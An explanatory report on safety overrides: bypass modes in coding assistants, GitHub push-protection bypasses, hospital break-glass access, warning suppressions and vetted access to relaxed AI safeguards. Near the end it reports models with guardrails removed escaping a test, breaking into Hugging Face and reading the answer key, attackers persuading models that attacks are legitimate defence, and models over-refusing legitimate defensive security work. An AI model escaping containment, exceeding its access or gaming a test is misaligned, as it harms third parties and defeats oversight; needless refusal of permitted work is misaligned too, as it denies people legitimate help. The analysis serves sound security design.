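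### A name that states the danger

Claude Code's flag for bypass mode, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, names both the protection it removes and the risk. Codex uses similar names. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the `danger-full-access` setting removes the sandbox boundary, and the `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` flag removes the approval prompts too.

These names probably deter few people. Many Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode anyway, and new wording alone had little effect on Chrome's override rate. A proper test would offer the same switch to two similar groups of users, with a mild name for one group and an alarming name for the other.

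An alarming name also helps people who didn't type it. A colleague who reads a shared script will notice the word "dangerously", and an administrator can search for it. Codex loses some of this benefit by accepting `--yolo` as a short form of its longest flag.

The word "danger" can also lose its force through overuse. Codex's Linux sandbox doesn't work in some Docker containers, so OpenAI advises users to set up the isolation in the container and then run Codex inside it with `danger-full-access`. The advice is sensible, but it gets those users used to typing "danger" for something fairly safe. A different name for the setting when the container provides the sandbox would reserve `danger-full-access` for riskier cases, such as running Codex on a laptop that stores customer passwords.

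### An accurate account of what stays protected

Codeep, a small coding assistant, also has a `--yolo` flag. According to its earlier help text, even with the flag on, Codeep would ask before changing files that determine what runs later, such as Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically). This was true only of the assistant's file-editing tools, and a shell command could change the same files without a prompt. Codeep's *v3.9.2* (2026) corrected the help text in October.

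A user who trusted the old text could have run Codeep on an unfamiliar project, expecting to be asked before anything planted a script there. An overstated protection is therefore worse than an undocumented one, because people take risks relying on it.

Users could misread a similar protection in Claude Code. Bypass mode still prompts for some deletions of critical folders, but Anthropic describes this as a check on `rm` and `rmdir` commands that the program recognises. Users shouldn't assume that it covers a deletion inside a Python script. They can also turn the prompt off, so the documentation has to include this exception where it describes the protection, as Anthropic's now does.

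### A visible off state and an easy way back

Claude Code users can press Shift+Tab to change the mode shown in the status bar. Codex users can switch to a read-only mode with the `/permissions` command. Both are quick ways to return to a safer setting, but the user has to remember that she needs one.

People forget to turn safety controls back on, like the Cursor user who left delete protection off after an earlier job. An on-screen label might have helped, but Chrome's "Not Secure" label was easy to miss, so a label is a weak safeguard by itself. A control that turns itself back on works even if nobody notices it was off.

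### Narrow scope and automatic expiry

If a tool has only one off switch, people who want to get rid of one annoyance have to turn off all the other safety controls too. Someone tired of prompts may not mind the sandbox, and Codex lets her turn off the prompts alone. She can also keep some kinds of prompt and have Codex automatically refuse requests that would have triggered the others.

The simplest design has an override expire when the session ends. Codeep doesn't save the confirmation settings that `--yolo` changes, so the confirmation questions return in the next session. With a short expiry, though, the user has to repeat the override and may start doing it without thinking. Chrome's designers faced the same trade-off when they made overrides last a week.

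### Push protection: a block with a stated reason

GitHub's push protection scans code for secrets, such as passwords and access keys, before accepting an upload. If a developer has left a cloud access key in a settings file, GitHub rejects the upload. She can remove the key and try again, or upload it anyway after choosing one of three reasons: the scanner is wrong, the secret is only for tests, or it is real and she will fix it later. GitHub opens a security alert if she chooses the third reason, and creates an alert that is already closed if she chooses either of the others.

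This gives the reason a real effect, but it also gives a developer in a hurry a motive to call a real key a false positive. At first, a false label could also keep a bypass unnoticed, because people watching a repository's alerts got no email about secrets marked as tests or false positives. GitHub (2022) then began emailing customers of its paid security product about every bypass.

In September 2026, GitHub added a second check for developers who promise to fix an exposed secret later and don't. GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026) describes an optional rule that stops developers from merging their changes into the shared code while an alert about a secret in those changes is open. The rule checks for open alerts, so a real key that someone has labelled a false positive would apparently still get through.

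Some bypasses may create no alert. By default, a setting on each GitHub user's account protects uploads to public repositories. According to a guide on git.cynarski.dev, bypassing this protection creates no alert unless the repository has its own push protection. The developer still sees the block and has to decide what to do, but nobody else is notified.

An organisation that doesn't want developers to make the decision alone can turn on delegated bypass. GitHub's *Delegated bypass for push protection* explains that chosen people and teams can still bypass a block directly, while everyone else has to ask. GitHub's *Bypass requests for push protection* describes what happens next:

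1. The reviewers get an email with a link to the request, which shows who tried to upload the secret, when, and in which file and commit.
2. They have seven days to approve or deny it before it expires.
3. If they approve, the developer can upload the code with the secret in it. If they deny the request, she has to remove the secret first.

An organisation can also write a program to answer the requests according to its own rules.

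Waiting is the main drawback. A developer who is repairing a broken service at night can't wait until morning. According to GitHub (2024), organisations can see how many requests are in each state and the mean time to review them, but the mean can hide long waits. If reviewers answer nine requests in ten minutes each and the tenth in three days, the mean is over seven hours, which is far from any developer's actual wait. An employer worried about covert workarounds should look for long waits like the three-day one, because office workers told Kirlappos and colleagues that they borrowed accounts when access took too long.

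### How often do developers bypass it?

Organisations can see how many secrets push protection has blocked and how many times their developers bypassed it, according to GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* (2023). GitHub doesn't appear to have published a bypass rate for all its users.

The closest figures come from *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022), which studied a similar tool at a large, unnamed software company. The tool gave developers about 142,000 warnings between June 2019 and May 2020.

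| What the developer did | Share of warnings |
|---|---|
| Removed the secret | 26.2% |
| Left out the file or abandoned the work | 22.4% |
| Bypassed the warning once | 44.2% |
| Bypassed it permanently | 7.2% |

Developers therefore bypassed just over half of the warnings. The researchers then surveyed 113 developers who had done so in the previous week. Half said that the warning was wrong or that it concerned something already in the code. Another 41 (36%) said the secret was real. Of these, 16 had already removed it, nine intended to, and 16 had no plans to. If these answers were typical, real secrets got past the tool in nearly one warning in five. Even if a developer later removes a secret, a colleague could already have copied it, so the company also has to cancel it and issue a new one.

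Some developers bypassed real warnings because they faced a deadline or thought the secret was unimportant. Others may have found the secret too hard to remove. Developers who removed it needed 6.6 upload attempts on average, compared with 2.6 for those who bypassed the warning once. A few warnings took hundreds of attempts, which inflates these averages, but Rahman and colleagues still read them as a sign that developers struggled to fix the problem. Clearer instructions for removing a secret might prevent more bypasses than a sterner warning.

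The figures also give some support to temporary exceptions. Developers chose the one-time bypass about six times as often as the permanent one. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because a permanent bypass counts only once however many later warnings it prevents.

GitHub's own bypass rate may well be lower, because by default it blocks only the types of secret it can recognise precisely. The control also still helps, even with an open bypass. Truffle Security, which makes its own secret scanner, scanned 224 million public repositories for *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026). It found that push protection had roughly halved the rate at which the secrets that push protection recognises reach public code. The scan compared rates over time, so other changes in how developers handle secrets could have contributed.

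The same scan found 199,843 working credentials in files last changed after GitHub turned push protection on by default in February 2024. This figure doesn't measure how often people bypassed the protection. Of all the working credentials in the scan, 51.8% were of types that GitHub doesn't block by default, and some of the files could have contained their secrets for years before somebody edited another line.

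GitHub has since used the same design for AI agents. When an agent working through GitHub's connection service tries to send a secret to a public repository, the service blocks the request and provides a link for users who want to proceed anyway, according to GitHub (2025).

### Break-glass access: open now, explain later

An emergency doctor may need the record of an unconscious patient who isn't listed as hers in the computer system. Break-glass access, an emergency override named after the glass over a fire alarm, lets her open the record at once and logs that she did. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a Norwegian thesis, explains that hospitals need something like this because care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, and because in a crisis clinicians' access to information matters more than privacy.

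A reviewer can't approve such a request in time, so the patient's privacy depends on checks afterwards. Staff who know that someone may later ask why they opened a record have a reason not to look up a neighbour or an ex-husband.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital whose electronic records relied heavily on such exceptions. Staff used them so often, and so widely across the hospital, that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. It's more likely that the ordinary access rules didn't fit the way people worked than that most of these staff were snooping. But once overriding the rules is routine, a logged override is no longer a sign that anything unusual has happened.

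A large hospital can't check that many entries. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, which simulated auditing at a fictional hospital, concluded that auditing every entry would be unfeasible and that checking even a few percent would be a very large task. Suppose 5,000 employees each use the override twice a week, and an auditor needs 15 minutes to find out whether one access was justified. Checking all 10,000 entries would take 2,500 hours a week, or about 67 full-time auditors. Two auditors could check 3% of the entries, but if they chose them at random, they would miss about 97% of improper accesses.

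Auditors can do better by reading selected entries, such as those where an employee opened a colleague's record or nobody treated the patient afterwards. The hospital can also reduce the number of entries by giving staff ordinary access to the records they regularly need. Røstad and Edsberg used the logs to work out what better access rules would require. According to the simulation study, basing access on decisions about a patient's care instead of on job roles would probably ease the problem and save the time staff spend unblocking records.

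### Who reads a software log?

The same problem can arise with coding assistants. Codex's log is off by default, and OpenAI advises people who turn it on to check periodically for changes to the approval and sandbox settings. For push protection, *Github Push Protection Bypass Detected* (Faisal, 2024) provides a ready-made rule that finds bypasses in GitHub's audit log, so a security team doesn't have to search it by hand.

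When GitHub scanned its own code for secrets, it got more than 20,000 alerts. About 18,000 came from just five repositories full of inactive or fake secrets, many of them there to test the scanner. GitHub closed these in bulk within days, but took nine months to deal with all the alerts. For every alert they dismissed, staff recorded a reason and a comment giving context, such as a link to an approved exception. A comment like that takes more effort than choosing "false positive" from a menu, and a reader can check it.

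GitHub also made the cleanup one of the engineering standards it measures teams against. This probably helped get the work done, but it also gives a team that is behind a motive to dismiss real alerts as false. The comments partly guard against this.

### Exceptions that outlive their cause

Programmers have long been able to switch off individual warnings from a code checker, or static analysis tool, which looks for likely mistakes in a program without running it. A developer who disagrees with a warning can add a suppression comment, which makes the checker ignore that warning in one part of the code. The exception is narrow and visible to anyone who reads the code, but it normally has no expiry date.

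The usual justification for suppressing warnings is false alarms. Over two-thirds of the papers reviewed in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) described them as a recurring problem for developers. But developers may also suppress warnings that are right. For *Quieting the Static* (2023), Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis searched 1,425 Java projects that used the checkers FindBugs or SpotBugs, then examined samples of the suppressions and the surrounding code. False alarms accounted for only a minor share of the suppressions, and a significant number of suppressions left a weakness in the code that somebody would have to deal with later.

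This differs from the secret scanner survey, where half of the developers blamed the tool. The difference could arise because the tools look for different things. Who made the judgment also matters, because the surveyed developers were assessing their own decisions, while Liargkovas and colleagues were assessing other people's.

SpotBugs has a field where developers can justify a suppression, but they may leave it blank. If it were compulsory, developers would have to write something, but not necessarily anything useful. GitHub's short menu of reasons is quicker to fill in and makes the answers easier to count, and developers can add details in a comment when the stakes are higher.

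A suppression can also stay in the code after the original problem has gone. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends making developers aware of these useless suppressions and of the risk of hiding a warning unintentionally. Suppose a developer silences a warning for a whole file because of one harmless line, and a colleague later deletes that line. If someone then makes a real mistake of the same kind further down, the checker won't report it because the suppression is still there.

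Toolmakers have begun to add checks for such leftovers. JetBrains' *Redundant suppression* describes an inspection that reports suppressions a developer can safely remove, and PVS-Studio's *Comments that outlived errors* (2026) introduces a similar feature. Cobbs (2025), in *RFR*, discusses one for the Java compiler. The discussion includes whether the compiler should also warn about a comment that turns off these warnings when there are no such warnings left to turn off.

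This kind of expiry is often better than a time limit. A harmless line of code may stay harmless for ten years, and asking the developer to renew the exception every month would only annoy her. A time limit makes more sense for an action such as deleting files, where the need passes within minutes.

### A switch for a mass-deletion check

Suppose a company's coding assistant includes a check that stops any program it starts from deleting more than 100 files within a minute. A developer asks the assistant to clear out an old build folder, and the check blocks the deletion. Following the same order as ISO 14119, the designer first offers a safe way to do the job, which here is to move the files to the trash for a week. The developer needs the disk space now, so she chooses permanent deletion instead and sees this message:

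> Permanently delete 4,212 files in `shop/build-old`?
>
> We found no other copy of 38 of these files.
>
> The mass-deletion check will be off for this folder until the command finishes. It stays on for all other folders. Turning it back on will not restore deleted files.
>
> Your team lead will see this request and your reason.

The buttons read "Move to trash", "Delete permanently" and "Cancel". To delete the files permanently, she has to pick a reason: the files can be rebuilt, there is a backup elsewhere, the check is wrong, or the job is urgent and she will explain later. If she chooses "urgent", the entry stays open until she explains.

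By default, the exception covers one command. For a job with several steps, she can extend it to 30 minutes. The screen then shows "Mass deletion allowed in `shop/build-old`, 24 minutes left" beside a button that turns the check back on. After 30 minutes, the check turns back on automatically. A deletion already under way can finish, because stopping it halfway could leave the folder in a worse state.

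People who write scripts can use the flag `--allow-permanent-mass-deletion`, followed by a folder name. The flag has no short form and doesn't accept the whole disk or the home directory.

The check has to run where the operating system deletes files. If it only read the assistant's commands, a Python script could still delete files in any folder, and the message would be wrong in the same way as Codeep's help text. The check also has to follow links to their real location, or an exception for one folder could lead to another accident like the one that destroyed 48,000 files.

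The log entry for this deletion would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who and when | M. Osei, 14 October, 15:07 |
| Control | Mass-deletion check |
| Scope | `shop/build-old` and its subfolders |
| Files requested and deleted | 4,212 requested, 4,212 deleted |
| Files with no other copy | 38 |
| Reason | Can be rebuilt |
| Check back on | 15:09, when the command finished |
| Read by | Team lead, 15:20 |

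The team lead gets a message immediately when someone permanently deletes files that have no other copy, as happened here. He can ask about the 38 files while the developer still remembers what they were. All other entries go into a weekly summary, grouped by folder and reason. If the same build folders appear every week, the company should exempt them from the check, so that uses of the switch stay rare enough to be worth reading about.

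Nobody has tested this combination of features. A company that built it could randomly give half of its teams a version without the required reason or without the expiry, then compare how many files each group had to restore from backup.

### Does the log send people back into hiding?

One objection is that the developer may not want her team lead to see the request. If a record makes people nervous, they will find a way to delete files without leaving one, and the open switch will have achieved little. Some evidence supports this. When Rahman and colleagues piloted their survey, some developers were nervous about answering and worried about being blamed for security problems in their code, so the researchers made the final survey anonymous.

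Yet the secret scanner at the same company recorded a user identifier with each action, and developers still bypassed it openly about 73,000 times in a year. Recording who bypasses a control evidently doesn't deter everyone from doing it openly. The figure excludes cases where developers disguised a password so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, so we can't tell from it how many people the log did deter.

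How people react probably depends a good deal on what happens to the first few who use the switch. Others have little reason to avoid it if the team lead responds to a log entry by fixing the check or helping to recover a file, but a strong reason if entries turn up in performance reviews. The company can help by recording only what the log's reader needs, such as the number of files and the folder, but not file names or the developer's conversation with the assistant. It should also tell people beforehand how it will use the log. It can't honestly promise never to discipline anyone, because someone could knowingly destroy customer data and lie about the reason, but it can handle such misconduct separately from ordinary use of the switch.

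The mass-deletion check can also show whether people are secretly working around it. The easiest workaround is to delete files in batches just below the limit, say 95 at a time. The check already counts files, so it can record the number of batches of 90 to 100 without recording who deleted them. If these batches become much more common after the team lead starts reading the log, while use of the switch falls, people are probably avoiding the switch because of the log.

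## Who should be allowed to switch a control off?

A log lets a team lead ask about a deletion afterwards, but whether the developer should have been free to make it depends largely on who bears the loss if she is wrong. If she uses bypass mode for a hobby project on a machine with nothing else on it, she risks only her own work, and nobody has much reason to stop her. If she does the same with her employer's code, the employer bears most of the loss. If the machine can also reach customers' records, the loss may fall on people who have never heard of the assistant.

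### When ignoring security advice is rational

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made an economic case for trusting users' judgement. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he argued that users are often right to ignore security advice, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm the attacks do to them. Everyone has to follow the advice every day, but only a few people become victims.

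One of his examples is phishing. He estimated that it caught 0.37% of users a year and supposed that each victim lost 10 hours dealing with the consequences, which averages 2.2 minutes a year per user. Checking web addresses for fakes for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. Even advice that prevented all phishing would save time only if people could follow it in less than 0.4 seconds a day.

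Herley applied the same reasoning to browsers' certificate warnings, and knew of no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. This example is weaker because the warnings may deter a method of attack, a benefit that a count of rescued users leaves out. Herley himself points out that phishing sites almost never use certificates, because attackers would rather do without one than risk a warning.

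He argues that following the advice takes more effort than it saves, which counts against it no matter who bears the loss. He also argues that users gain little from being careful because banks cover most fraud, but this considers only the users' own losses. American rules limit a customer's liability to $50 if she reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it, even if she was negligent. Carelessness can therefore be rational for the customer even when it is expensive for the bank.

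The same test applies to permission prompts. Suppose reading them properly takes a developer five minutes a day, or about 18 hours a year, and lowers the yearly chance of a disastrous deletion by one percentage point.

| What the deletion would destroy | Hours lost if it happened | Expected hours saved per year by reading |
|---|---|---|
| A week of her own work | 40 | 0.4 |
| A month's work by ten colleagues | 1,600 | 16 |
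| Records that 1,000 customers would each need five hours to replace | 5,000 | 50 |

With these invented numbers, she should skip the prompts when only her own work is at stake. The decision is close when her colleagues' work is at stake, and her employer is better placed to make it because it pays for both her time and theirs. Reading the prompts is clearly worth the effort when the customers' records are at stake, but neither she nor her employer gets most of the benefit, so both could rationally choose bypass mode and leave everyone else worse off.

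Herley wants experts to find out how often each kind of harm occurs and to ask users for effort in proportion. He notes that he isn't recommending that users ignore security policies. His approach would improve the decision about the colleagues' work, but it wouldn't give the developer or her employer a reason to care about the customers.

### How coding tools divide the decision

In Claude Code, developers choose their own permission mode and save their own rules unless their employer overrides these with managed settings. The sample file in Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* stops Claude Code from reading two places where projects often keep passwords, disables bypass mode and makes Claude Code ignore developers' own permission rules. Administrators can also choose the mode sessions start in, or disable auto mode.

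Anthropic reserves a few decisions for a person. For example, no allow rule can approve the deletion of a critical folder in advance, and Claude Code prompts the user before any action that matches an "ask" rule, even in bypass mode. The user can still approve these actions, so Anthropic mostly decides when Claude Code has to ask.

Other makers divide the decision in similar ways. OpenAI (2026) doesn't let its own staff use Codex's full access setting, and it ties sign-in to the company's workspace, which makes it harder to avoid the rules with a private account. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a settings file for the company's assistant, CoCo, that users can't modify. But the setting that forces the sandbox on works only in the command-line version, so a developer who moves to the desktop app could lose that protection without meaning to.

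Claude Code's managed settings can also fail to apply. If an organisation sends policies from two sources, Claude Code by default takes most settings from the higher-ranked one and ignores the other without a warning. If an administrator bans bypass mode in a file on every laptop, an unrelated policy that a colleague sets in the web console could cancel the ban. Policies stored on a laptop also don't apply to sessions that run on Anthropic's servers. Administrators can check a machine with the `/status` command, which lists the sources that Claude Code used and skipped.

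A company could set different rules for different groups by giving each group its own settings file. For example, it could forbid bypass mode on machines that can reach customer data and allow it for a team that works in disposable containers. The web console doesn't yet support different settings for different groups.

No matter who controls the switch, the assistant should not be able to use it, because an assistant that can edit its own settings can remove any limit set there.

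### What happens when a company forbids bypass mode?

As far as we can tell, nobody has published figures on what developers do after their company disables bypass mode, so we don't know how many turn to broad allow rules or shadow AI instead.

An administrator can disable broad rules by making Claude Code ignore developers' own rules. But this also discards sensible rules, such as one that lets the assistant run a project's tests. Unless the administrator writes the safe rules for them, developers in Manual mode will then see more prompts, which gives them more reason to leave that mode.

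The effect of banning bypass mode probably depends largely on what the company still allows. If auto mode remains available, developers who are tired of prompts have an approved way to avoid them. If the company disables auto mode too, they can only answer the prompts, whether or not they read them, or switch to a tool or account the ban doesn't cover. GitHub applies its ban to people whose Copilot licence comes through the company, so it presumably wouldn't apply to a developer using a personal subscription.

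### When strangers could be hurt

The people in the earlier examples mostly turned a control off to get their work done. Safeguards inside AI models also have to stop people who want to do harm. These safeguards block or limit help with things like breaking into computers or making biological weapons. If anyone could turn them off, the people who gained access to that help would include criminals.

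This changes the case for an open off switch. Suppose 10,000 people turn off a model's safeguards, and 9,999 do nothing harmful while one breaks into a hospital's computers. The average harm per user comes entirely from that one person. A confirmation screen won't stop him, and a log helps only after the attack, if he can be identified.

Switching off a control can also hurt strangers when nobody means them harm. In July 2026, OpenAI tested models whose guardrails it had removed for the exercise. According to Cisco Talos, the models broke out of the test by accident. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they got into its production database and read the answer key to the test. Hugging Face had no part in the decision to remove the guardrails, but according to the security training organisation SANS,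 it had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

### Access by application

Anthropic offers the same underlying model with two sets of safeguards, as Fable and as Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Most users lose little by staying with Fable. On a test of scientific tasks reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

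People who do security work can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards on Mythos and some other models to different degrees.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on power grids or interbank transfers |
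| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations applying for Red Team Access must also confirm that they carry out background checks and control the devices their testers use. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. No tier permits extortion or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain data so it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access.

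This is much like GitHub's option to send bypass requests to a reviewer, except that the reviewer works for the maker rather than the user's employer. Having the maker review requests makes sense when outsiders would bear the harm, because an employer could approve something risky that mainly benefits itself. Anthropic isn't neutral either, since it earns money from the customers it approves, but it has less to gain from any single application than the applicant does.

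Stability AI's *Custom Safeguards / Request to Disable Default Safeguards* describes a simpler procedure for customers of its image generator. A customer explains how it moderates content, provides evidence that this works and signs an agreement accepting responsibility. If Stability AI is satisfied, it lets the customer disable the default safeguards, which the customer's own moderation is supposed to replace. But the published procedure includes no check after approval, and the agreement does little to help somebody whose face appears in a fake image.

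### Why not take the user's word for it?

A model could instead relax its safeguards for anyone who claims to be authorised to do the work. This is quick and excludes nobody, but attackers can make the same claim. Reuters journalists Soni and Singh report that attackers in recent break-ins tricked models into treating their work as legitimate defence.

Older models seem to have had trouble using claims of authorisation at all. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defended computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of the requests in which the student mentioned being authorised, for instance by writing "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% of the others.

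Students may have mentioned their role mainly when asking for something sensitive. Campbell and colleagues therefore removed the role claims from refused requests and tried again, which lowered the refusal rate for that set of tasks from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of those requests might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The three models also date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. A model still can't verify a role that someone claims in a chat. Vetting relies instead on documents and registries, which are harder to fake.

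### Who gets shut out?

Vetting excludes some people who would do no harm. An independent researcher can get only Defense Access, whatever her record, even if she writes exploits to find flaws before criminals do. A small testing firm without industry accreditation or similar proof must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work for a client. A new firm may struggle to win clients without the tools its competitors have.

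Approved users can also lose access through no fault of their own. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the US government placed export controls on Mythos and Fable in June 2026. Anthropic apologised to Mythos customers for the disruption and later restored access for some American organisations.

When Anthropic launched Fable in June, it said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Even with that low average, the safeguards could be a serious obstacle for specialists. If 4% of all sessions involved security or biology research, the safeguards could interrupt every one of them without the average reaching 5%.

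### Do blocked users turn to open models?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run it on their own hardware. The developer then can't see how people use the model or withdraw it from someone who misuses it. If vetting pushes legitimate users towards these models, developers lose some of the visibility that is meant to justify vetting.

The best-documented case is Hugging Face's response to the July attack. Its security team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and first sent them to leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, so the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the blocked models were Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers, and finished in hours what would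 usually take days (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

In this case, the safeguards clearly caused the switch to another model. The switch did no apparent harm to anyone else, and it wasn't covert, since Hugging Face published an account of it. But the case is little guide to how often this happens, because Hugging Face's business includes hosting open-weight models. Cisco Talos thinks most organisations couldn't have changed models in the middle of an incident, and some of those would have had to continue without one.

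Even with better vetting, Hugging Face might have switched from the commercial models to GLM 5.2, because running a model on its own systems also kept attacker data and stolen credentials inside the company. Its co-founder Clement Delangue called for all defenders to have powerful models without restrictions, but the company's disclosure says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

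Evidence from other users is weaker. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. His company benefits when people use several models, and he didn't say how many users had left or whether they had chosen open-weight models.

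Anthropic has also reduced the number of people who need an exception. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before, but fewer blocks alone can't show that, because a safeguard that misses more attacks also blocks fewer requests.

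The Cyber Verification Program now covers incident response, which Hugging Face needed help with, but a company has to apply before it needs access. According to SANS, the attack lasted about four days. Even if Anthropic met its two-day target, a company that applied on the first day would have got its answer halfway through the attack. Hugging Face and SANS advise defenders to have an open-weight model ready beforehand. Organisations that follow this advice will have a model that nobody outside can monitor, whether or not Anthropic approves their application.
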